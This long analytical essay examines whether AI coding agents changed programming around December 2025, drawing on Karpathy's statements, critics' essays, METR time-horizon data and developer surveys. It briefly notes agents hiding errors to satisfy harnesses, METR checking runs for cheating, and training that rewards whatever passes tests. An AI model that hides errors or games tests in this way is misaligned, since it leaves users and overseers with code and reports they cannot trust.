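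Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes his survey last winter of more than 300 developers, most of whom reported a similar shift. One senior engineer in Silicon Valley, a sceptic until he tried Claude Code, told him that it had changed his job "overnight". People with a dramatic story may be more likely to answer such a survey, so it is better evidence of what the change felt like than of how common it was. Quartz reports that the writer and programmer Paul Ford, who wrote "I am less valuable than I used to be," was using subway rides to finish projects that had sat in folders for a decade.

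Willison points out that Shopify chief Tobias Lütke made few contributions on GitHub from June to November 2025 and markedly more in December, January and February. This fits Karpathy's date well, and it is better evidence than a recollection because GitHub logged the activity as it happened. However, the record counts changes to code without measuring their value, and Lütke is not a typical programmer.

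Guo told Karpathy that engineers on a team her investment firm works with no longer write code by hand and spend the day whispering to their agents through microphones. She said she had thought they were crazy but now believed they were just ahead. Guo invests in AI companies, so she too has a financial interest in the technology.

### Was typing ever the hard part?

Few of the sceptics denied that agents could write code. On 29 December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the programmer Jason Gorman, who argued that the hard part had always been "knowing exactly what to ask for", whether programmers used punched cards or prompts. In March, Willison (2026) quoted David Abram, who wrote that "the hardest parts of the job were never about typing out code". Abram had struggled most with understanding systems, debugging, designing software that could handle heavy use, and making decisions that would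 save months of trouble later. He thought LLMs could not solve any of these problems.

If they are right, there is a limit to how much agents can help. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code, and an agent cuts that to nothing. The other 60% of the work remains, so the programmer can do at most 1.67 times as much (1 ÷ 0.6). But the engineer who wrote to Newport guessed that a week's task now took him two days, or 60% less time. Either writing code had taken up most of his week, or Claude Code was also doing some of the work that Abram thinks it can't do. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Karpathy's agent debugged its own camera dashboard. Abram's claim that people must still decide what should exist is more convincing.

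On 26 February, the day after Karpathy's post, Tsonev called AI-assisted coding useful but overhyped. He valued it for first drafts and routine code, but worried that developers would lose basic skills and that companies would judge productivity by shallow measures. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, companies like Meta and Uber were using one such measure, tracking employees' AI token use in performance reviews. An engineer there might run agents all day just to please a manager, so counts of users could overstate how many engineers agree with Karpathy.

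The Pragmatic Engineer also reports a warning from Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode. He said that agents were lowering the standard of what teams released and discouraging them from tidying up old code, and that they didn't make teams faster. His view deserves extra weight because he would benefit from saying the opposite. The technology chief of Sentry, which makes software for tracking errors, thought that AI made it easier to start a project but slowed development later by producing bloated code. Karpathy had complained about bloat too, and disagreed with them mainly about whether the benefits outweighed it.

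### "Coding is solved"

By the summer of 2026, the argument centered on the slogan "coding is solved". In *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, Mastykarz (2026) accepts that agents are getting better at turning a well-specified problem into working code. He compares them to word processors, which "solved" journalism only in the sense that they made it easier to produce text.

Mastykarz says the easiest way to convince yourself that coding is solved is to build a small app with clear requirements and few constraints. One of his examples is a personal dashboard, which is what Karpathy's agent built in February. In a large organisation, even adding a button raises questions that have little to do with code, such as which team owns that part of the product, whether an existing service already does the job, why nobody added the button before, and what else it will affect. A model that seems magical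 on a weekend project can therefore seem merely helpful at work.

This is a good reason not to generalise from Karpathy's projects, but it doesn't show that the difficulty is permanent. A company can write down who owns what and let an agent search the record. An agent will struggle more to find out why nobody added the button if the only person who knew has left.

Investors may also have confused writing code with the whole job. Quartz reports that IBM lost roughly $40 billion in market value in one day after Anthropic announced that Claude Code could translate COBOL, an old language many banks still use, into modern languages. Analysts objected that modernising a mainframe involves far more than converting its code.

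The angriest attack on the slogan is Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, an essay of 26 September that blames "token sellers" for spreading it. Ewerlöf isn't opposed to AI. He adopted coding tools early and has built his own harness. He names four kinds of software that people can use without reading the code:

- personal software
- prototypes that test whether an idea is feasible
- throwaway automation whose results are easy to check
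- software meant to cause harm, such as a cyberattack

Most paid engineers work on something else, such as healthcare, finance or aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people. Ewerlöf argues that someone has to be accountable for these systems. An AI can't be, because nobody can fine or imprison it. People can't take responsibility for code they don't understand either. How much time they should spend understanding it depends on the risk, which rises with the number of users and falls if they can contain a failure or notice it quickly.

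Programmers routinely take responsibility for code they haven't read, including the libraries and operating systems their programs depend on. But somebody else usually understands that code and can repair it. If an agent wrote a hospital's booking system and no one read the code, there may be nobody who understands it well enough to repair it. Karpathy's position is closer to Ewerlöf's than the slogan suggests, since he also said that people should review code according to how much they care about it, and that professionals remain responsible for security holes.

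Ewerlöf and Karpathy disagree more about what the agents' success means. Ewerlöf thinks coding is one of the last areas that current LLMs will take over, because code has to be logically right. In his view, agents succeed only because harnesses feed errors back to the model until it has fixed or hidden most of them. Karpathy sees the same feedback as the reason coding has improved so fast. In an April post that Willison quoted, he wrote that tests give a clear signal for training, and that AI companies concentrate on coding because businesses pay well for it. Karpathy has the better argument, because programmers also rely on error messages and tests, and nobody concludes from this that they can't code. But Ewerlöf is right that hidden errors are a danger.

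In August, Willison (2026) had quoted Paul Dix on a program much larger than a weekend project. Dix said AI wrote a million lines of code, then refined them over a couple of months until the program ran reliably on millions of developers' machines. The AI was converting existing software to another language, so it could compare its results with the original. Dix thought that critics made too much of this advantage, and that AI could build highly complex software wherever people gave it proper direction and set up a way to verify the results. That would cover much professional work, but a programmer adding a new feature, such as a button, has no finished version to compare it with.

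Ewerlöf reports that his essay reached second place on Hacker News and drew 476 comments in three days. He calls the response overwhelmingly positive and takes it as a sign that many people agree with him. This is weak evidence of agreement, because people also vote for essays they want to argue about.

In the April post, Karpathy attributed the disagreement to people judging AI by very different products. OpenAI's free voice mode could get simple questions wrong while its best paid Codex model spent an hour restructuring an entire codebase. This probably explains why many people outside the industry were unimpressed, but it doesn't explain the views of Raad or Ewerlöf, who build coding tools themselves.

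### How independent was Karpathy?

When Karpathy spoke to Guo in March, he didn't work for an AI laboratory, and he gave her reasons to value that. He said that laboratory employees have a "huge financial incentive" and that there are things they can't say and things their employer wants them to say. "They're not gonna twist your arm, but you feel the pressure," he told her.

In the same interview, Karpathy said a disadvantage of independence is that the laboratories are secretive, so an outsider's judgement of where the technology is going will inevitably start to drift. Palazzolo had raised this in *Is Andrej Karpathy Right About Overhyped AI?* in October 2025, when he was the sceptic. She pointed out that he didn't work at an AI laboratory, but thought he probably still had "a decent pulse on things". The drawback matters little for his claim about how well agents write code, because he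 was using the same products as everyone else, but it matters more for his predictions.

Karpathy also told Guo that he might like to return to a lab for a while, and she joked that he was looking for a job. Two months later he joined Anthropic. In Roytburg's headline he "defects", but he had left OpenAI more than two years earlier. So he was independent in March, but he had some reason to stay on good terms with possible employers.

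There is little sign that this influenced what Karpathy said. He publicly criticised Claude and Codex in October, when their makers would have preferred praise, and his January notes list Claude Code's faults in detail. On the podcast he said that he preferred Claude's personality to Codex's, which he found dry, but that agents still frustrated him. His own account of working in a laboratory gives readers reason to be more careful with what he has said since May.

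Karpathy's enthusiasm is a bigger reason for caution than his career. In March he was directing agents for up to 16 hours a day, was anxious about falling behind, and tended to blame himself when the agents failed. Someone in that state can accurately report what an agent built in half an hour, but may not be the best judge of how an ordinary programmer's week has changed.

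## What changed in the models around December 2025?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released five strong coding models between 18 November and 18 December 2025. The best measurements show that agents were improving very fast that winter, but at roughly the same pace as they had all year. Agents may well have become good enough for Karpathy to hand over work that he couldn't before, even though the models probably didn't improve abruptly.

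### Five models in a month

| Date | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| 18 December | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI |

The November dates come from TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), and the December dates come from OpenAI's announcements, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025).

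Press accounts usually single out Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, wrote in January that the two models had reset expectations of coding agents. It quoted Gergely Orosz, who called the releases of November and December "the tipping point where AI got really good at generating code".

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex was better at long jobs because it had improved compaction, which condenses a session's history when the context window fills up. Karpathy had praised the new agents for this kind of long-term coherence. Opus 4.5 was also much cheaper than the previous Opus, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). Some programmers who had been using a smaller Claude model to save money could now afford the best one, so the improvement they saw was larger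 than the one from the old Opus to the new one.

Scores on standard tests improved only slightly. SWE-bench Verified measures how many real bugs from public repositories a model can fix, and checks the fixes by running tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, 77.2%. Opus 4.5 failed on about a sixth fewer bugs than Sonnet 4.5. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, Opus 4.5 scored 152, compared with 148 for Sonnet 4.5 and 153 for Gemini 3 Pro (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.5*).

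These scores don't show agents going from not working to working. But Karpathy's claim was mainly about long tasks, and most of these tests involve fairly short ones.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's "time horizon" is a measure of the length of task an AI agent can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that it should complete half the time. METR estimates it like this:

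1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can score. The January 2026 version has 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another 4.5, the task counts as 3 hours long (√(2 × 4.5) = 3).
3. It runs the agent six times on each task and checks for cheating.
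4. It fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

The curve has this form, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two estimates imply a β of about 0.4, a gentle slope. The model should succeed on about 96% of one-minute tasks, 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

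The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people used as the baseline to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than a colleague who already knew the code.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Two programmers with similar-sized jobs could therefore have very different opinions of the same agent.

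### A jump or a steep trend?

The table gives 50% horizons in hours, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which moved to a larger set of tasks in January. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Original 170 tasks | Newer 228 tasks |
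|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2.0 (1.0–4.2) | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 (1.4–6.9) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | | 5.9 |
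| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 (5.3–66) |

One way to look for a jump is to project the existing trend forward from GPT-5 to 24 November, 109 days later, when Opus 4.5 was released. On the newer tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which predicts about 6.4 hours. Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours, slightly below the trend. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days, which predicts 3.6 hours. Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours, about a third above the trend. Neither gap means much, because GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks.

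The improvement was more abrupt for people who used only Claude. On the original tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's best coding model rose from 2.0 to 4.8 hours in eight weeks, when the trend predicted about 2.6. This is the best evidence in METR's data for a jump that autumn, though the size of the jump depends somewhat on the harness. In a different harness, the horizon rose from 2.7 to 4.5 hours on the same tasks. Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, so a programmer who always used the best available model would have noticed a smaller change.

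The next step was larger still. Cotra, who works at METR, estimated in March that Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the horizon of Opus 4.5 in two and a half months. It solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably. If there was a jump, it was arguably in February rather than December, but an interval that runs from 5.3 to 66 hours can't settle this. (Some accounts give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, the figure METR published before it corrected a statistical mistake in March.)

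The intervals are so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such errors tend to shift all the models together, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore more reliable for the pace of progress than for how long a task a given model can do.

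Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of 2025 more impressive, since most of it came after models had passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute that horizons were growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) did dispute it, in February, but horizons have kept rising steeply since.

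By May 2026, the best models had become too capable for METR's test. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not measure reliably beyond that. On 20 November, METR published a new assessment with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in *The Information*, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so December 2025 looks like an early part of a longer rise.

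The measure may stop making sense at around a week. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split the debugging of one failed test among several people, but a month-long software project is often made up of shorter jobs. An agent that can reliably do those jobs and keep good notes might manage a project of almost any length.

### Why steady progress can feel sudden

Errors accumulate over a long task, so steady improvement in each step can make a sudden difference to the result. The table shows what happens in a task of 100 steps, where any mistake is fatal, as the error rate steadily halves (at 98% reliability per step, for example, 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13):

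| Mistakes per 100 steps | Tasks finished |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 78% |

The programmer's decision to delegate can change even more abruptly. Suppose such a task takes four hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the programmer has lost that hour and still has to do the task by hand. Delegating therefore takes 1 + 4(1 − p) hours on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so it saves time only if p is above 25%. At 13% the programmer should do all of these tasks by hand, and at 37% the programmer should delegate all of them, so one ordinary improvement in the model is enough to reverse the habit. Karpathy's switch from using agents for 20% of his coding in November to 80% in December could have happened this way.

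This arithmetic holds only if every step is equally risky, mistakes are independent and the agent can't repair them, but in practice it often can. If an agent still makes two mistakes per 100 steps but notices and fixes three-quarters of them, an average of 0.5 remain, and it finishes 61% of the tasks instead of 13%. Karpathy's word "tenacity" roughly describes this improvement in checking its work. A harness that makes testing easier can have the same effect as a better model.

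METR's results don't closely fit a constant-risk model, in which Opus 4.5 has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. That model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR estimated 27. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than the constant-risk model predicts, and less often on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. The Decoder also noted that older models had about the same 80% horizon. Opus 4.5 therefore mainly gave agents a fair chance at longer jobs they had usually failed, rather than making them dependable on all tasks.

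### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning helps explain why progress in coding has been so fast. For example, a model in training might try to fix the online shop's shipping bug 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the shop's code. If five attempts pass the automated tests, the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make the choices in those five more likely and the choices in the other eleven less likely. It repeats this with a huge number of other tasks. The model learns to search a repository and recover from errors without being shown how, because attempts that do these things well pass more often.

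Code suits this method because many programs already have tests that a computer can run cheaply at any time. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, since the result may take years to become clear and experts may still disagree about it.

The method rewards whatever passes the tests, so it doesn't reward the model for asking about cases the tests don't cover, such as the shop's discounted orders.

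Reinforcement learning probably made the trend steeper, but there is little evidence that it produced a leap in December. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that much more reinforcement learning could have given models an eight-hour horizon by then. Instead, the horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps. Outsiders can't tell exactly what made Opus 4.5 better, and TechTalks complained that the design of Claude models was the least transparent.

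### Jaggedness

The two reasons Karpathy gave in April for the progress in coding also roughly explain jaggedness. On this account, a model is good at a task to the extent that a computer can check the result and AI companies choose to train for it. No test can measure whether a joke is funny, and few businesses would pay for a better one, which helps explain why models kept repeating the one about atoms.

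Verifiability alone doesn't make a model good at something. A computer can check answers to chess puzzles perfectly, yet Opus 4.5 solved only 14% of Epoch AI's chess puzzles, while an OpenAI model released seven weeks earlier solved 48%. Anthropic may have put less effort into chess, but Epoch AI's scores can't confirm that.

METR's November assessment supports the other half of the formula. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet by then the same generation of models could do a week's worth of well-specified programming.

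This affects how far METR's horizons apply to ordinary work, because its main tasks are the kind that companies can train on. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. If the trend had continued, the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure was about 12 minutes.

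The size of that gap is doubtful. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which Naam derived from Epoch AI's index, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even a ratio of ten instead of 133 would largely explain why Karpathy's friends and a bank's programmers disagree about whether agents work. Karpathy's camera dashboard was close to a METR task, with clear instructions and an obvious test of success.

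### November, December or the holidays?

Willison (2026) dates the change to November. In a post of 4 January, he called it a moment when models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which is the same mechanism as in the 100-step task. He dated both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 to November, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.2 until 11 December. His later collection of posts on the subject names Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5.1 models instead, which fits the November date.

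*November Inflection* (2026), published on programmer Martin Fowler's website, repeats the mistake about GPT-5.2. It gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". This is plausible, since people used the two together and couldn't easily tell which had improved. METR's comparison of harnesses suggests that the model mattered more. On the same tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in one harness and 4.5 in the other, and it beat Sonnet 4.5 by a wide margin in both. But both harnesses were METR's own testing setups, so the comparison can't show how much Claude Code improved that autumn.

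Practice must also have helped. Karpathy was working obsessively with agents, and on 26 December he said he still had a lot to learn. But slowly getting better at writing instructions should produce a gradual change, and he went from 20% to 80% agent coding in about a month. More likely, a better model made practice worthwhile, and the practice then made the model more useful.

The holidays gave many programmers time to try the new models on projects of their own. LLM Wiki's *AI Inflection Point (November 2025)* describes engineers returning to work in the new year and realising what had changed. A draft wiki page is a weak source, but the idea makes sense. Agents also do best on side projects, so a programmer who first tried Opus 4.5 over Christmas would have seen it at its most impressive. This could explain why so many people noticed at once. It can't explain METR's results, and it is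 a weaker explanation for Karpathy, who ran his own company and had been trying agents on his code since at least October.

The two dates are consistent if Willison was dating the release of the models and Karpathy was dating the change in his own work. Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, so Karpathy didn't have it for most of that month, when he did 80% of his coding by hand. December was the first full month in which he could use it.

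## How many programmers now work this way?

In March 2026, Karpathy told Guo that a random software engineer's workflow was "completely different as of December". At that time, probably fewer than two in five programmers used an agent every day. In January he had guessed that "well into double digit percent" of engineers were going through something like his own change, which was much more accurate. Agents spread quickly, and by the summer roughly half of programmers used them daily. Most people ran one agent at a time and watched it fairly closely.

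### What surveys mean by "using AI"

Karpathy was talking about programmers who give an agent whole bugs to fix, or who haven't typed any code for months. Programmers who only accept autocomplete suggestions all day, or occasionally ask ChatGPT about an error message, can also truthfully say that they use AI.

In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). It reached 83% in the 2026 survey (Ardan Labs, *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust*, 2026). On these figures, AI tools had almost finished spreading before December 2025, but agents had not. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used agents at work in late April 2026, up from 31% in the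 2025 survey, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%.

These samples aren't random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that it reworded its main question about AI in 2026. The April survey had only 1,100 respondents and asked about agents in any kind of work, so it would count an executive whose agent sorts email. The share who used no AI rose from 14% to 21%. Few programmers were giving AI up, which suggests that Stack Overflow reached a different mix of people.

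JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells its own coding agents, got much higher figures. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Use agents | Use them daily |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack Overflow | 2025 | | 31% | 14% |
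| Stack Overflow | Late April 2026 | 1,100 | 59% | 37% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Over 15,000 | 90% (weekly) | 68% |
| Stack Overflow | Published October 2026 | 30,903 | About 55% | About 40% |

The last row is an estimate. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used AI and 66% of those used coding agents, which is about 55% of all respondents. Of those who used coding assistants or agents, 73% did so every day. If the same share holds for agents alone, about 40% of all respondents used them daily.

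Part of the gap between 40% and 68% arises because JetBrains counted only people in programming jobs, while Stack Overflow's survey is open to anyone. JetBrains also weighted its answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its products. According to gu-log's *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), JetBrains kept both AI and its own name out of the advertisements for its January survey to avoid attracting enthusiasts. But the 90% figure covers the use of agents "in one form or another", which may include fairly light use. JetBrains's figures for seven tools add up to only 110%, so the total can reach 90% only if few people use more than one of them or many use other tools.

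Survey wording can also lead to an undercount of programmers who use agents. In its 2025 survey, DORA, a research programme on how companies develop software, asked separately about text prediction, chat, coordinated code changes and "agent mode". This is better than asking a single question about AI, but DORA's *Survey Questions* defines agent mode as AI "autonomously operating in the background". A programmer who watches Claude Code fix a bug in a terminal might reasonably answer that they never use agent mode.

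Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. That appears to be the share of daily AI users, not of all respondents. Of these users, 26% spent one to two hours a day with it, 24% two to four hours and 31% four hours or more.

### Karpathy's random engineer

In January 2026, 18% of professional developers used Claude Code at work, 18% used Cursor and 3% used Codex, according to JetBrains' two reports. Some used more than one, so between 18% and 39% used at least one of the three. That range fits Karpathy's "well into double digit percent", but some Cursor users may have used only its autocomplete, and trying an agent at work is a smaller change than the one he described.

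His March statement is less well supported. In Stack Overflow's April survey, about five weeks after the interview, 40% of full-stack developers (who work on both the visible part of a website and the software behind it) said they used agents daily. A full-stack developer picked at random from the survey probably didn't use an agent every day, let alone have a completely different workflow.

Much of the growth came later. By May–July, 39% of professional developers were using Claude Code and 16% were using Codex. Karpathy's own habits changed in December, but his description of a random engineer was a few months early.

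Karpathy's habit of running many sessions at once was unusual even among people who used agents. In April, a single agent was enough for 69% of Stack Overflow's respondents, while 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used agents that overlapped or worked together. Respondents also limited their agents' autonomy, with 63% rarely or never letting them run entirely on their own and 60% blocking them from making system changes without approval.

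None of these questions measures how many programmers have stopped typing code. Spotify may have had some by early 2026. AI Productivity's *AI Coding Agents Now Write 4% of GitHub Commits* reports that some developers there "haven't written code since December", but this remark is second-hand and gives no number. A better clue comes from a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI generated 56% of their code in 2026, up from 28% in 2025 (*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026)). If AI wrote everything for some of them and an average of 45% for the rest, the first group would be 20% of respondents. That is probably too high for programmers in general, because people who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it, according to the survey's introduction (reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

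### Traces on GitHub

Researchers can also look for what agents leave behind in public code. Suppose a programmer at the online shop asks an agent to fix the free-shipping rule. There are three places where it might leave a trace:

- The pull request. An agent that runs on a company's servers may open it under its own account name.
- The commit. Claude Code normally signs its commits, so the record lists it next to the programmer.
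- The project's files. A file such as CLAUDE.md suggests that somebody has used an agent.

Programmers can easily remove these traces, often without meaning to. Many teams "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one, which can delete the agent's signature. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) notes that Codex leaves no public mark when it runs from the command line, and that work done in an editor usually appears under the programmer's name. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found no commits attributable to an agent in 27% of new projects with agent files. Either the programmers had set up agents and hardly used them, or the signatures were missing.

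*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports traces of agents in 15% to 19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects, gives a range of 22% to 29% by 21 February 2026. Robbes and colleagues repeated the analysis in early April and got 26% to 33%. The share rose steadily, with no sign that most projects switched to agents in December. These figures also overstate how many programmers had switched, because one commit signed by an agent, from one contributor, is enough to count a whole project.

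Counts of pull requests put more weight on busy programmers:

| Date | Pull requests | Share from agents |
|---|---|---:|
| October 2025 | To 1 million critical open-source repositories | 2% |
| March 2026 | On GitHub | 17% |
| May 2026 | To 1 million critical open-source repositories | 10% |
| September 2026 | On GitHub | Over 40% |
| October 2026 | Public ones in 32 programming languages | 30% |
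| Late October 2026 | The latest 1,805 public ones | 21% |

The figures for critical repositories come from AI World (2026), and those for October 2026 from Amplifying. The March and September figures are GitHub's own, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They count pull requests that began as an agent's draft, and probably include private projects, which outsiders can't see. That helps explain why they are higher than Amplifying's. In its December edition, Amplifying (2026) found agents' marks on 17.8% of 1,990 recent pull requests. This is weak evidence of a decline, because a few busy projects can skew a sample taken at one moment.

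GitHub may also be missing some agents' pull requests. It counted 110 million drafted by agents in September, about six times as many as in March. That count and the two percentages imply that pull requests not attributed to agents rose from about 90 million a month to as many as 165 million. Other automatic programs may account for some of that increase, but people are unlikely to have nearly doubled the number they made by hand in six months just as agents became popular.

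The share of pull requests made with agents can differ from the share of programmers who use them. If one programmer in ten used agents and opened six times as many pull requests as each of the others, agents would account for 40% of the total.

GitHub data also give little support to a turning point in December. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* describes a gradual rise in the share of pull requests opened by AI, from almost none in early 2025 to about 10% late in the year, with no clear connection to particular models. AI's share of pushes (uploads of commits) jumped from 2–3% to 5–7%, but only around the model releases of February and March 2026. GitHub reported that activity picked up around June, and credited better models, better tools and more use of agents on remote servers.

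Claude Code accounts for most of the visible growth. Amplifying estimates that its marked pull requests rose from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.6 million in late October 2026. Codex had 318,000 a week, not counting its command-line work. In February, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share of public commits at 4% and predicted that it would exceed 20% by the end of the year. By late October, Claude Code had marked 19.4% of the public pull requests in Amplifying's sample, but this percentage isn't comparable with the predicted one because a pull request can contain any number of commits.

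### What "AI writes 90% of our code" means

AI companies report that AI writes a much higher share of their own code, such as 70% to 90% at Anthropic early in 2026. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that agents opened nearly half of the pull requests at the companies that had adopted AI most heavily.

A share of code can mean several things. Suppose an agent writes 600 lines for the shop's gift-wrapping option. The programmer deletes 200 of them and adds 100, half of those by accepting autocomplete suggestions. The company could then report any of these figures:

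- 80%, if it counts the agent's lines in the finished code (400 of 500)
- 86%, if it counts every line anyone wrote, including the deleted ones (600 of 700)
- 90%, if it counts autocomplete as AI too (450 of 500)
- 100%, if it counts pull requests that involved an agent

None of them measures how much work the agent saved, and an agent scores higher if it writes more code than necessary. If a programmer writes 100 lines and an agent adds 1,000 where 100 would have done, the AI's share of the code is 91% instead of 50%. Finding out whether programmers get more done requires measuring time or finished work.

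### Who has changed less

Agent use differs most between new and old software. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 72% to 76% of projects created after August 2025, more than twice the share among older ones. Among new projects with such traces, 41% had them in over a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older projects. Within the older group, 29% of the youngest tenth had agent files, compared with 11% of the oldest tenth, which were at least 11 years old.

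Starting a project with agents is easier than introducing them into code that a team has maintained for a decade. But many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, so their creators were likely to be enthusiasts. The new projects also used more Rust, Python and TypeScript, and less Java, C and C++, than the older ones. Large companies keep much of their code in private repositories, which the public counts exclude.

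Daily use of agents also varied by industry. In Stack Overflow's April survey, it was 55% in financial technology, 44% in software development, 35% in government, 31% in banking and 17% in energy. The survey had 1,100 respondents across 13 industries, an average of about 85 per industry, so each figure could easily be off by ten points. The gap between financial technology and banking is still large enough to take seriously. Both industries handle other people's money, so the risk of a mistake can't fully explain the gap. Banks' older systems and stricter rules may matter more.

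Figures by country mostly cover single products, so a low figure may only mean that programmers in that country prefer another product. Claude Code's share was 47% in the United States and 39% worldwide in mid-2026. In China, Cursor's share fell from 28% in January to 16%. In India, 15% of developers used Google's Antigravity at work.

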